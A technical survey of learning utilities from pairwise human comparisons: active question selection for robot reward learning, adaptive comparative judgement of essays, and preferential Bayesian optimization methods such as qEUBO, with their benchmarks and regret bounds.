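Bıyık and colleagues compared three methods: a Gaussian process with chosen questions, a Gaussian process with random questions, and a linear reward with chosen questions. The first tests used simulated people and two simulated tasks. In the first task, a car drives near another that is cutting in, and each trajectory has four features, such as speed and distance to the other car. In the second, a robot arm hits a falling capsule towards baskets, and each trajectory has two features. The true reward was either linear or quadratic, with random coefficients. Each experiment ran five times, with up to 200 questions.

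When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process predicted answers better than the linear model, whose accuracy varied widely from run to run. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. On both tasks, the Gaussian process learned considerably faster from chosen questions than from random ones.

That last result depends partly on how Bıyık and colleagues built the test set. Random controls mostly produce dull trajectories, such as a car that edges back and forth, so they kept only test trajectories that differed from each other by at least a set amount. They acknowledge that with a very large test set, random questions can look as good as chosen ones or better. Their choice is reasonable for a robot that must judge unusual movements, but it favours a method that asks about such movements.

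The user study had ten participants, aged 19 to 28, who taught a one-armed Fetch robot a version of mini-golf. Each person first gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot had no access to the scores or the targets' locations, and controlled only the speed and angle of its shot. Each person answered 50 questions in shuffled order, 15 for each method and 5 random ones for testing. The robot then played the best shot according to each method, and the person rated each shot from 1 to 9.

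| Method | Test answers predicted (± standard error) | Rating of the final shot (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% ± 4 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% ± 6 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 62% ± 7 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

The advantages of the first method were statistically significant, but there were only 50 test answers in total, so the difference in accuracy is 37 correct predictions against 31. The ratings are stronger evidence because they measure whether the robot learned to play the shot the person wanted.

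The comparison with random questions is also more informative than the one with the linear model. A linear reward in speed and angle always has its maximum near a corner of the range of possible shots, so it can't be highest at a target in the middle. A linear model could represent such a target if its features included the distance to each target, but then someone would have to tell the robot where the targets are.

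Information gain rewards learning about bad shots as much as good ones, so queries meant to find the best option use a different score.

### Volume removal and questions nobody can answer

Before information gain, a popular rule in robotics was volume removal, which Dorsa Sadigh and co-authors proposed in 2017 for choosing the robot's next question. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible reward by the likelihood of the human's answer. Before rescaling, these products sum to less than one, and the volume removed is the shortfall. If the average predicted probability of an answer is p̄, that answer removes 1 − p̄. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) describes the rule as choosing the question that maximizes the smaller of the two possible removals.

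With two options, the smaller removal is the lower of p̄ and 1 − p̄, which is largest when p̄ is one half. The score depends only on the average prediction, so it ranks questions in the same order as the entropy of the outcome. Both questions in the two-hypothesis example get the top score.

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove that a pair of identical trajectories always maximises volume removal, since every hypothesis gives each answer a probability of 0.5. They argue that volume removal worked in practice only because the optimiser usually stopped at a different, local maximum. The proof requires the two answer probabilities to sum to one, but Bıyık and Sadigh sped up sampling by replacing the Bradley–Terry probability with a simpler function that equals one for both answers when the trajectories are identical. If the volume-removal score also uses that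 function, an identical pair removes no volume, so the proof may not cover every implementation.

Near-identical pairs are a more realistic problem. In an example from the 2019 paper, a robot is learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and every preferred speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Volume removal can lead it to ask about 4.9 against 5.1, which divides the range in half, but nobody can answer that question reliably. If the person's utility falls by one unit for each metre per second away from their preferred speed, and √2σ = 1, the answer gives about 0.02 bits of information. Asking about 3 against 7 also divides the range in half, but gives 0.87 bits.

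The 2019 paper compared the two rules in four simulated environments, with linear rewards and 100 random reward functions. The robot learned faster with information gain in all four, and that rule led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Then 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on the Fetch robot answered 15 questions from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced them. They found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks and, on the two simulated tasks, preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same advantage using the same environments and study design, so it adds little independent evidence.

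The 2019 paper makes questioning less tiresome by adding an "about equal" answer and a stopping rule. A person picks v over u with probability 1/(1 + exp(δ + f(u) − f(v))), where δ sets how large a difference they notice. The same formula with u and v swapped gives the probability of picking u, and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". With δ = 1 and equal utilities, that answer has a probability of 0.46. The stopping rule subtracts a penalty from each question's information and ends the questioning when no question's information exceeds its penalty. The paper's proof that this rule is optimal treats the later questions as fixed in advance. With adaptive questions, it could be better to ask a high-penalty question first if its answer showed which question to ask next.

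### Batches

Choosing one question at a time can be slow. In the five simulated tasks that Bıyık and Sadigh used, the original volume-removal method took an average of 79 to 189 seconds per question, mostly to draw new samples from the posterior and search over trajectories. They therefore selected ten questions at once and updated the posterior only after all ten answers, which reduced the average to between 4 and 6 seconds.

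The drawback of batching is that later questions can't depend on earlier answers in the same batch, and the highest-scoring questions tend to be near-duplicates. If a batch contains the 0.9 and 0.1 question twice, the first answer provides 0.53 bits and the second only 0.21. An equally informative question about something unrelated would have added another 0.53 bits.

All four of their methods start from 500,000 random pairs of trajectories. The simplest takes the ten pairs with the highest scores. The others first shortlist the top 200 and then look for variety:

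- **Medoids:** divide the shortlist into ten clusters and take the most central question of each.
- **Boundary medoids:** do the same, but only with questions on the outer edge of the shortlist.
- **Successive elimination:** find the two most similar questions, drop the one with the lower score, and repeat until ten remain.

Over ten runs on a simple test system with noisy answers, successive elimination needed, on average, the fewest questions of the four, and taking the top ten needed the most. All four needed more questions than the one-at-a-time method and fewer than random selection. But on two of the other tasks, the one-at-a-time method learned poorly, probably because its search over trajectories got stuck.

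Part of the speed gain comes from the batch methods picking questions from a list prepared in advance, while the one-at-a-time method searched a continuous space for every question. Bıyık and Sadigh argue that the one-at-a-time method would still be slow with a list, because it needs new posterior samples for each question. The later Gaussian process simulations also chose questions one at a time, but they avoided the continuous search by using a prepared set of trajectories and avoided the sampling by using the Laplace approximation.

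Ten people also answered 150 questions chosen by successive elimination. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for the tossing task. Most participants had similar driving preferences, but one preferred a collision to leaving the road.

### Marking essays by comparison

Schools face the same problem when they grade essays by comparative judgement. Teachers repeatedly pick the better of two essays, and a Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into scores. Each essay usually gets about ten comparisons. Adaptive comparative judgement chooses each pair based on earlier results.

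Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of choosing pairs in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*. The two simple ones were random pairs and pairs without repeats. A third took the pair with the most uncertain result. The other three were knowledge-gradient rules, which calculate how much each possible answer to a question would change some property of the ranking. These properties were the order of the essays, the uncertainty about their ranks, and the separation of their scores relative to the posterior uncertainty.

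The tests used simulated judges, 5 to 25 essays and 5 to 30 comparisons per essay, with 50 runs of each combination. The standard deviation of essay quality was 15 points, and the noise added to each essay in a comparison ranged from almost none to 10 points. A judge picks the better of two essays 15 points apart 98 per cent of the time at a noise level of 5, and 86 per cent of the time at 10.

Choosing the most uncertain pair recovered the ranking best at noise levels up to 5, and the separation rule did best at 10. This is probably due to the weakness in outcome entropy that Houlsby and colleagues describe. Outcome entropy equals information gain when there is no response noise, but with noisy answers it also favours pairs that are unpredictable only because the judges are inconsistent. Jayasinghe and colleagues explain their result similarly. They did not include information gain, which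 corrects directly for the judges' inconsistency.

The two best rules differed little. With ten essays and 100 comparisons, both typically left 2 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order at a noise level of 5. At a noise level of 10, the separation rule left 3 and the uncertainty rule left 4. The uncertainty rule was better at recovering the probabilities of each essay's possible ranks, so the choice also depends on whether a school needs a ranking or an accurate measure of uncertainty.

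Jayasinghe and colleagues also replaced some answers with coin tosses. At a noise level of 5, replacing 30 per cent of them barely affected the ranking from the uncertainty rule, which suggests that the rule can tolerate some careless judging. They suggest that schools could save money by mixing random outcomes with real judgements, but this doesn't follow, because a coin toss contains no information about the essays. A school that can afford only 70 judgements should use those 70 alone, an option the study did not test.

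### Does choosing the questions bias the posterior?

Adaptive questions depend on earlier answers, which might seem to invalidate the analysis. The probability of a whole session is the product, over all rounds, of

P(question given the earlier questions and answers) × P(answer given the question and f)

The first factor doesn't contain f, so it is the same for every hypothesis and cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the posterior. The posterior is therefore the same as if the same questions had been fixed in advance. This fails if whoever picks the questions has information that the model lacks, as when a teacher reads the essays before pairing them.

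Simple averages don't have this protection. Suppose v and u are equally good, and a robot asks a person to compare them, stops if v wins and asks once more if u wins. Then v's share of the wins in a session averages 62.5 per cent. A Bayesian model given one win for each option still centres its estimate of their difference on zero, whatever the stopping rule.

Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that the posterior also converges on the true scores under adaptive selection, provided that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and every pair receives a minimum share of the comparisons in the long run. Rules that always choose the highest-scoring pair can violate the second condition. After 450 comparisons of 15 essays, the uncertainty rule had selected only 49 per cent of the possible pairs and the separation rule 66 per cent. The rankings were still as accurate as when a fifth of the comparisons were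 chosen at random, because indirect comparisons connected the essays.

All of this assumes that the model is right. If it is wrong, the choice of questions can hide the error. In the mini-golf study, the questions chosen using the linear model covered only shots at the edges of the range, so the answers could hardly reveal that someone wanted a target in the middle. Persistent errors in the answers can cause similar trouble. If a teacher has misread an essay, asking about it again makes the model more confident without correcting the mistake.

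In education, Tom Bramley warned in 2015 that adaptive pairing inflates reliability scores, which estimate how much of the variation between marks reflects real differences in quality. This can happen, for example, when essays that win early by luck are then compared mainly with other winners. Few later comparisons test the gap between them and the early losers, so a method based on point estimates can treat that gap as a real difference.

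Random questions can reveal such errors because the model did not select them. Bıyık and colleagues set aside five per person to measure accuracy. A larger share might also be practical, since making up to a fifth of the questions random hardly changed the final rankings in the essay simulations.

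## Searching for the best option: the qEUBO method

Often a person only wants to find the best option. Someone designing a computer-animated flame, for example, doesn't need accurate utilities for the flames that look wrong. Preferential Bayesian optimization searches for the option with the highest latent utility, using only comparisons as feedback.

The search repeats the mini-golf robot's loop of fitting a posterior, choosing a question and adding the answer. It ends by recommending the option with the highest posterior mean. It needs a different acquisition function because information gain would waste questions on ranking the poor options. Of the 4,950 pairs among 100 options, only the 99 that include the best option matter for identifying it.

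The search also has to include unfamiliar options, since one of them may be the best. Brochu and colleagues describe a trade-off between trying areas of high uncertainty (exploration) and trying areas likely to improve on the best option so far (exploitation).

### Early rules for choosing a pair

In 2010, Brochu and co-authors used such a search for animation design. *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes how it chose each pair. The first option had the highest posterior mean among those already shown. The second had the largest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which its utility would exceed that mean, counting any shortfall as zero. A 2014 system for adjusting hearing aids instead kept the winner of the last question as the first option.

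*Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017), by Javier González and co-authors, searches for the Condorcet winner, the option that would beat each of the others more often than not. It ranks options by their soft-Copeland score, the probability that an option beats an opponent drawn at random from the whole range. The paper proposes three acquisition functions: pure exploration, expected improvement in the Copeland score, and a form of Thompson sampling.

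The drawback is that the average takes a lot of computation. For continuous inputs it is an integral over the whole range, and the search has to compute it for every candidate. On a grid with ten values per input, each candidate has about 100 opponents with two inputs and about a million with six. Astudillo and colleagues consider the two Copeland-based rules intractable even for a moderate number of inputs. If a single utility function generates the answers, the score is also unnecessary, because the option with the highest utility always has the highest score.

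### The expected utility of the best option

Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, proposed a simpler rule for pairs, which the 2023 paper extended to questions with q options:

qEUBO(x₁, …, x_q) = E[ max( f(x₁), …, f(x_q) ) ]

Here E is the average over the current posterior. The search shows the person the set of options with the highest score.

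For two options and a normal posterior, the score has a formula. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the posterior means, Δ = μ₁ − μ₂, and s the standard deviation of f(x₁) − f(x₂). The better utility equals f(x₂) plus the difference f(x₁) − f(x₂) whenever that is positive, so

qEUBO(x₁, x₂) = μ₂ + Δ Φ(Δ/s) + s φ(Δ/s)

Suppose the current favourite has a mean of 1. A familiar rival has a mean of 0.8, and its difference from the favourite has a standard deviation of 0.2. The pair's score is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.841 + 0.2 × 0.242 = 1.02. An unfamiliar rival has a mean of 0.5, but its difference from the favourite has a standard deviation of 1.5. That pair's score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.631 + 1.5 × 0.377 = 1.38. The table also includes a pair of unfamiliar options that both look poor, and it gives the information gain for each pair when √2σ = 1.

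| Pair | Posterior means | Standard deviation of the difference | qEUBO | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite and familiar rival | 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Favourite and unfamiliar rival | 1.0 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.38 | 0.42 |
| Two poor, unfamiliar options | −3.0 and −3.0 | 2.0 | −2.20 | 0.54 |

Comparing the two poor options gives the highest information gain. qEUBO ranks that pair last because even the better of the two is unlikely to be good.

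qEUBO's advantage over information gain may be small in practice. Lin and colleagues tested both rules on problems, such as vehicle design, in which a person compares the outcomes of slow experiments. The simulated people picked the worse option 10 per cent of the time, roughly the error rate in pilot studies with data scientists and engineers at Meta, who took about 8 to 13 seconds per comparison. When the comparisons included only outcomes that the experiments could plausibly produce, two-option qEUBO did at least as well as every alternative, but information gain came close.

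### Why it is the best last question

Suppose the next question is the last one, after which the computer will recommend the option with the highest posterior mean. Let V(X) be the expected utility of that recommendation if the question shows the set X. Subtracting the current highest posterior mean from V(X) gives the knowledge gradient, an acquisition function from ordinary Bayesian optimization. It measures how much the question is expected to improve the recommendation.

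Maximising V directly is slow, because for every candidate question the computer has to work out what it would recommend after each possible answer. Astudillo and colleagues prove that maximising qEUBO gives an equally good question if the answers contain no errors. The proof has two steps:

1. The computer could always recommend whichever option the person picks. That option is the best in X, so its expected utility is qEUBO(X). The actual recommendation is at least as good, so V(X) ≥ qEUBO(X).
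2. For any question X, let X⁺ be the set of options that the computer would recommend after the various answers. The best member of X⁺ is at least as good as the one it ends up recommending, so V(X) ≤ qEUBO(X⁺).

Now let X* be the set with the highest qEUBO score. For every question X,

V(X) ≤ qEUBO(X⁺) ≤ qEUBO(X*) ≤ V(X*)

so no question beats X*. The result covers only one step ahead. A question that is second best as a last question could still be a better start to a series of ten.

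### Noisy answers and the exact knowledge gradient

With errors, the equality becomes a bound. Astudillo and colleagues assume that the person picks option i with probability proportional to exp(f(xᵢ)/λ), which is the Bradley–Terry model when q = 2 and λ = 1. They prove that

V(X*) with noise ≥ (highest V without noise) − λC

The constant C, which is 0.28 for two options and 0.60 for four, comes from the utility lost when a person picks a worse option. If two options differ in utility by d, a person picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(d/λ)). The average loss is therefore d/(1 + exp(d/λ)), which is never more than 0.28λ. For the probit likelihood, Lin and colleagues prove a similar bound, with a loss of at most 0.43σ.

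The bound is useful early in a search, when a good question might raise the expected utility by several units. It doesn't guarantee any improvement near the end, when even an error-free answer would raise the expected utility by less than 0.28λ.

*Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, from January 2026, removes the need for a bound in the two-option case by computing the knowledge gradient with noise included. If the current posterior is normal and the likelihood is probit, the posterior mean of any option x after v beats u is

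μ(x) + (φ(τ)/Φ(τ)) × Cov( f(x), f(v) − f(u) ) / √(2σ² + s²), with τ = (μ(v) − μ(u)) / √(2σ² + s²)

This is the mean of a skew-normal distribution. A comparison has only two possible answers, so the rest of the calculation is a weighted sum of two terms. The look-ahead is exact, but the method still starts from a normal approximation to the current posterior.

The table gives the formula's result for each earlier pair that includes the favourite, assuming that the pair's two options are the only ones available and that √2σ = 1.

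| Rival | Value of an error-free answer | Value of a noisy answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.02 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The noisy answer about the familiar rival has no value because it cannot change the recommendation. Even if the rival won, the favourite would still have the higher posterior mean. qEUBO does not account for this because it scores every question as though the answer will be correct.

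The paper tested the exact method on six functions with two to seven inputs, using 100 questions after a random start. In the low-noise tests, simulated people made errors in 10 per cent of comparisons among the top 1 per cent of options. The exact method beat the two-option qEUBO and the other baselines on all but one function in these tests, and it also did well when the error rate was 30 per cent.

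In a case study with error-free answers, on a two-input function called Levy, qEUBO finished closer to the maximum than the exact method, with a regret of 0.0182 against 0.0191. Its later questions compared nearly identical options around the estimated maximum. The exact method kept its pairs further apart because its look-ahead wrongly assumed noisy answers. The difference in regret is tiny, but people would probably find qEUBO's later questions hard to answer.

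### How expected improvement gets stuck

Expected improvement works well in ordinary Bayesian optimization, where each trial returns a number. The version for comparisons, called qEI, scores a set of options by

qEI(X) = E[ max( best utility in X − I, 0 ) ]

where I is the highest posterior mean among the options already shown. If the best utility in X is almost certain to exceed I, the cut-off at zero hardly matters and qEI picks nearly the same questions as qEUBO. This is common early in a search. As I rises, the two rules diverge.

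Once the favourite's utility is well known, including the favourite in a question adds nothing to qEI, because the favourite can't improve on itself. This is sensible in ordinary optimization, where measuring the same option again adds little information, but it causes a problem with comparisons, because new options have to be compared with the favourite to find out whether they are better.

Astudillo and colleagues prove by example that qEI can fail forever. A simplified version of their example has three options. Option A is the favourite, with a known utility of 0. There is a 30 per cent chance that B and C are both good, with one worth 1 and the other 0.5. Otherwise both are bad, with one worth −0.5 and the other −1. In both cases, either B or C could be the better one.

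| Question | qEI | qEUBO |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| B against C | 0.300 | −0.050 |

Under qEI, the search compares B with C. They differ by 0.5 in both cases, so the answer shows which is better but not whether either beats A. The scores keep the same order after every answer, so the search repeats this comparison forever and always recommends A, and its average regret stays at 0.3. Under qEUBO, the search compares A with B or C, and the answer shows whether B and C are good.

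The same thing happened in a larger simulation that started with many comparisons between one good option and random alternatives, as when a company wants to improve on a setting it already uses. Regret stalled with qEI but kept falling with qEUBO. In the 2026 knowledge-gradient tests, however, a newer form of expected improvement was competitive with qEUBO, even though nobody had adapted it to comparisons.

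Astudillo and colleagues prove that, with qEUBO, the expected regret of the recommendation after n questions falls to zero faster than 1/n. In their proof, each question reduces the uncertainty about the ranking by an amount that depends on how likely the current recommendation is to be wrong. The total uncertainty is finite, so the search can't keep recommending the wrong option.

The theorem applies to pairs from a finite set of options. It also requires either that utilities differ by at least a fixed amount or that the person's error rate is the same for close and distant pairs. The usual combination of a Gaussian process and a probit likelihood on a continuous range meets neither condition, so the theorem gives only indirect support for the method as people use it.

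### Benchmarks with 150 questions

The 2023 paper compared qEUBO with random questions and four other acquisition functions on six problems with four to seven inputs. Three were standard mathematical functions. The others were a car-cabin design problem, real preferences over 100 kinds of sushi, and an animation problem where the goal was to make a particle effect look like fire. For the animation, people made 100 comparisons, and a model fitted to those comparisons then simulated the answers. Each run began with four random questions per input, followed by 150 chosen by the method being tested. The simulated answers contained moderate noise.

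qEUBO had the lowest regret on every problem except car-cabin design with two options per question, and on all six problems with four. Every method learned faster from four options than from two, and qEUBO seemed to benefit the most. Going from four options to six brought a smaller and less consistent improvement.

This comparison counts the number of questions but ignores the effort each one takes. Picking the best of four options provides the equivalent of three pairwise comparisons, but the person has to look at four options instead of two. If each option takes time to try, as a walking pattern does, asking about two at a time may still be better.

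qEUBO took about 7 to 12 seconds to choose a question, compared with 13 to 25 seconds for a method that maximises information about where the best option lies. Astudillo and colleagues suggest hiding the delay by preparing the next question for each possible answer while the person is still thinking.

Results on these functions also depend on how the tester sets them up. For example, the 2023 paper limited each input of the Ackley function to values between −2 and 2, while the knowledge-gradient paper used the original range, which is about 16 times as wide.

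### Decision trees in place of Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process doesn't show why one option should beat another. *DT-PBO*, first posted in December 2025, replaces the Gaussian process with a decision tree that people can read, but still uses qEUBO to choose the questions.

The tree divides the options by thresholds on their features. To score a possible threshold, the method counts the comparisons in which the winner lies above it and the loser below, subtracts those with the reverse order, and divides the absolute difference by the total number of comparisons. For example, suppose a threshold on oiliness is scored using ten comparisons between types of sushi. If only the winner is above the threshold in eight comparisons, only the loser is above it in one, and both are on the same side in the last, the score is 0.7. The method picks the threshold with the highest score and repeats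 this within each part. All options in a final part, or leaf, share one utility, and a Laplace approximation gives the uncertainty about it.

The tests used eight functions with two to six inputs, with 20 starting comparisons and 200 chosen ones, all answered without error. The tree did better than two Gaussian process methods on three functions, about as well on three others, and worse on two smooth ones. It also ran 10 to 400 times faster. On the sushi data, the tree and a Gaussian process each identified a person's favourite among ten kinds in fewer than nine questions about 70 per cent of the time.

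A tree can represent a sudden jump in utility, which a smooth kernel blurs, but it needs many splits to follow a gentle slope, so the method struggled on smooth functions with more than seven inputs. All options in a leaf have the same estimated utility, which means qEUBO can't choose between them. For lists of options, the method picks at random within a leaf. The posterior treats the tree as fixed and therefore leaves out uncertainty about where the splits should be.

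### Searching locally when there are many inputs

The number of possible options grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a search of the whole range can spend most of its questions in unpromising places. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, from June 2026, adapts three methods that search near a current point instead:

- **TuRPBO** chooses questions within a box around the best option so far. The box grows after a run of wins by new options and shrinks after a run of losses.
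- **GIPBO** chooses nearby comparisons that reveal the slope of the utility function, then takes a step uphill.
- **PrefSQP** compares the current point with random neighbours, estimates both slope and curvature, and moves towards the top of the fitted parabola.

The local methods did best on functions with many inputs and sharp peaks. In tests on a simulated walking robot with 102 control parameters and a simulated hopping robot with 33, TuRPBO found the best final settings. The local methods also tried fewer bad settings during the search, which matters when each trial uses resources.

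Methods that search the whole range remained competitive on smooth functions and on functions with few inputs. The local methods also depended on their starting points. The robot searches started from the best of several hundred random settings for the walker and 165 for the hopper, and the purely local methods were less reliable without this initial sampling.

Human judges would find it hard to make this many comparisons. The search on the walking robot used 1,020 further trials, ten per parameter, which would take almost three hours at ten seconds per answer. The results are more relevant to automatic judges, or to people who already have a reasonable setting and want to refine it.

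### Questions that share no options

On a continuous range, qEUBO almost always picks two options that the person has never seen. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive KappaSharp*, point out that the comparisons then form separate pairs, with no answers connecting them. After T such questions, there are T answers about 2T options. Each answer gives information about the difference in utility within a pair, and only the kernel links the overall levels of different pairs. This can make the Laplace approximation numerically unstable, because the data determine some combinations of utilities much more precisely than others.

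Their remedy, published in August 2026, adds a penalty to the calculation of the posterior mode. The penalty pulls each utility towards zero, more strongly where the prior is weak. They leave the penalty out of the formula for the posterior covariance because including it would make the model overconfident about unexplored options. The adaptive version applies the penalty only when the model has been confident about recent comparisons.

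They tested this on 11 problems with 5 to 20 inputs, asking 50 questions in each of 60 runs. The adaptive version significantly improved the final utility on five problems, by 9.7 to 24 per cent, and made no significant difference on the other six. These percentages are generally hard to interpret because the zero of utility is arbitrary. But the maximum of the ten-input Levy function is zero, so the 24 per cent gain there means the remaining regret fell by about a quarter.

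It is less clear that the missing links were the problem. When Shao and colleagues forced each question to reuse an option from the previous one, which connects the comparisons, the search did significantly worse on seven problems and better on none. The penalty, by contrast, adds no links. The kernel already connects many of the options, since options at 0.500 and 0.501 are separate points in the comparison graph but have almost the same utility. The improvement may therefore come mostly from more cautious estimates of the utilities, which a better choice of prior might also provide.

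## How many comparisons the search needs: the bounds of 2024 and 2025

As the required accuracy rises, the number of comparisons a search needs grows at the same rate as the number of numerical scores it would need, even though a comparison carries at most one bit. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, showing that an extra factor in an earlier bound was unnecessary. That bound, from *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), was an upper limit on the search's total regret. After T questions, it was worse than the limit for scores by a factor of about T^(1/4), which is 10 for 10,000 questions. Xu, Wang and colleagues thought this gap reasonable because scores imply preferences but preferences don't imply scores.

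### Regret over the whole search

The previous section measured the regret of the final recommendation. Cumulative regret also counts every option shown along the way, which matters if someone has to sit in each room temperature before judging it. If x* is the best option and question t compares xₜ with x′ₜ, then

R(T) = sum over t of ( P(x* beats xₜ) + P(x* beats x′ₜ) − 1 ) / 2

If the best option would beat the two options shown with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, the question adds 0.15 to the regret R(T). No question can add more than 0.5, so R(T) never exceeds T/2, and a bound that grows as fast as T is uninformative. If R(T) grows more slowly than T, the average regret per question falls to zero.

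Methods can rank differently on the two kinds of regret. Xu and colleagues found that, on 30 simulated utility functions, qEUBO had more than 2.5 times the cumulative regret of their own method but made a slightly better final recommendation.

### Maximum information gain

The kernel determines how much one answer reveals about other options, which affects how fast a search can learn. The bounds use the kernel on pairs from the start of this report, which gives the covariance between two utility differences. *Bandits with Preference Feedback* (Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, 2024) shows that a utility function and its differences have the same norm under their respective kernels. The norm measures how strongly a function varies compared with what the kernel makes plausible. Its square is the continuous version of the penalty fᵀΣ⁻¹f in the 2005 model.

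Let K be the matrix of pair-kernel values for T questions, and let λ be a constant that acts like a noise variance. The maximum information gain is

Γ(T) = maximum over all choices of T pairs of ½ ln |I + K/λ|

Γ(T) is a property of the kernel and doesn't depend on any answers, unlike the information gain from a single query. Suppose λ = 1 and every pair has a prior variance of 2. A hundred questions about one pair give an information gain of ½ ln 201 ≈ 2.7, while a hundred questions about unrelated pairs give 100 × ½ ln 3 ≈ 55. A smooth kernel makes most questions partly redundant, so Γ(T) grows slowly and the search can learn the whole function from relatively few answers.

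Kayal and colleagues point out that Γ(T) grows at the same rate for the kernel on pairs as for the original kernel, even though a pair has twice as many inputs as an option.

### Lopsided comparisons and the constant κ

The quantity κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) over all pairs of options, where p is the probability that one option in the pair beats the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 1/(p(1 − p)) equals exp(d) + exp(−d) + 2, where d is the difference in utility between the two options.

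The table shows how much an answer reveals about the size of d. Each answer adds p(1 − p) to the precision of an estimate of d. Seeing the exact difference between the person's two noisy valuations would add ⅓, however far apart the options are. The last column compares these two amounts.

| Utility difference | Chance that the better option wins | 1/(p(1 − p)) | Share of the information that remains |
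|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 22 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,028 | 0.014% |

For an evenly matched pair, reducing the difference to a single bit loses only a quarter of the information, because noise had already made the exact difference unreliable. If utilities range over [−5, 5], two items can differ by as much as 10, and it takes about 5,500 comparisons of such a pair to give as much precision as one comparison of an evenly matched pair.

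Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*. If the true and estimated utilities both clearly separate two options, they predict almost the same answer, even if the estimated gap is badly wrong. With a true gap of 5, the worse option wins only about once in 150 questions, so it takes many questions to find out that the gap isn't 10.

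However, a search can drop an option once it is clearly worse than another, without estimating exactly how large the gap is. A bound that multiplies the whole regret by κ is therefore probably too pessimistic.

### Three bounds compared

In POP-BO, the method of Xu and colleagues, each question compares a new option with the one introduced in the previous question. This suits tuning room temperature, since the occupant remembers the last setting and has to try only one more. To choose the new option, the method takes every utility function that fits the answers almost as well as the best-fitting one, and picks the option with the largest advantage over the previous one under any of these functions. Xu and colleagues gave the first bound on cumulative regret for a continuous range of options, whereas qEUBO's convergence result covers finite sets.

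MaxMinLCB, by Pásztor and colleagues, computes a lower confidence bound on the probability that each option beats each other option. It picks the option whose lowest bound against any rival is highest, then compares it with the rival that gives that lowest bound. Kayal and colleagues call their method MR-LPF.

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The last three columns give the power of T in each bound. The squared exponential kernel is suited to very smooth functions, and its Γ(T) grows only as a power of log T. The Matérn kernels have a smoothness parameter ν, which is lower for rougher functions. With d inputs, their Γ(T) grows as T^(d/(2ν + d)).

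| Method | Bound | Squared exponential | Matérn, ν = 1.5, one input | Matérn, ν = 1.5, four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POP-BO | (Γ(T)T)^(3/4) | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.18 |
| MaxMinLCB | Γ(T)κ²√T | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.07 |
| MR-LPF | √(Γ(T)T) | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

For the rough kernel with four inputs, both earlier bounds grow faster than T, so they don't guarantee that the search improves. In general, the POP-BO bound is informative only if ν > d, and the MaxMinLCB bound only if ν > d/2. The MR-LPF bound grows more slowly than T for every Matérn kernel. It also has the same form as the best known bound for numerical scores, which *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) gives as √(Γ(T)T).

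Even so, rough functions take many more comparisons to search than smooth ones. Under the MR-LPF bound, halving the error of the final recommendation takes about 4 times as many comparisons with the squared exponential kernel, and about 25 times as many with the four-input Matérn kernel. A lower bound from 2017 shows that rough functions are also hard to search using scores.

A search can't need far fewer comparisons than scores, because two noisy scores can be turned into a comparison. A method that needs T comparisons would also work with 2T scores. Kayal and colleagues give this only as an informal argument, because the 2017 result assumes normal noise and the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to Gumbel noise. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) proves a version of it for a model in which the choice probability is a linear function of the utility difference.

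### How MR-LPF works

MR-LPF divides the T questions into rounds. The first has about √T questions, and each later round has about √(T × the length of the previous round), until the questions run out. With 2,000 questions, the rounds have 45, 300, 775 and 880. Each round goes as follows:

1. Among the remaining options, ask about the pair whose utility difference is most uncertain, update the uncertainty and repeat until the round ends.
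2. Fit the utility differences to this round's answers by penalised maximum likelihood.
3. Compute a confidence interval for the probability that each remaining option beats each other one.
4. Eliminate every option that has an interval entirely below 0.5 against some rival.

For example, if an option has an estimated 0.30 chance of beating a rival, the search eliminates it when the interval extends 0.15 on either side of that estimate, but keeps it when the interval extends 0.25.

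The uncertainty in step 1 depends on which pairs have been compared, but not on the answers. This helps because the intervals are frequentist, meaning they must contain the truth in a stated share of repeated searches. When earlier answers influence the choice of later questions, as in POP-BO and MaxMinLCB, the intervals must be wider to maintain that coverage. Avoiding this widening removes a factor of about √Γ(T). A Bayesian posterior needs no such correction, as the section on choosing questions showed.

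The elimination step removes κ from the growth rate. If the first round is long enough, every remaining pair has a choice probability p between ¼ and ¾. Then 1/(p(1 − p)) is at most 16/3, so Kayal and colleagues use 6 in place of κ from the second round on. Pairs outside that range can appear only in the first round, which adds at most about ½√T to the regret.

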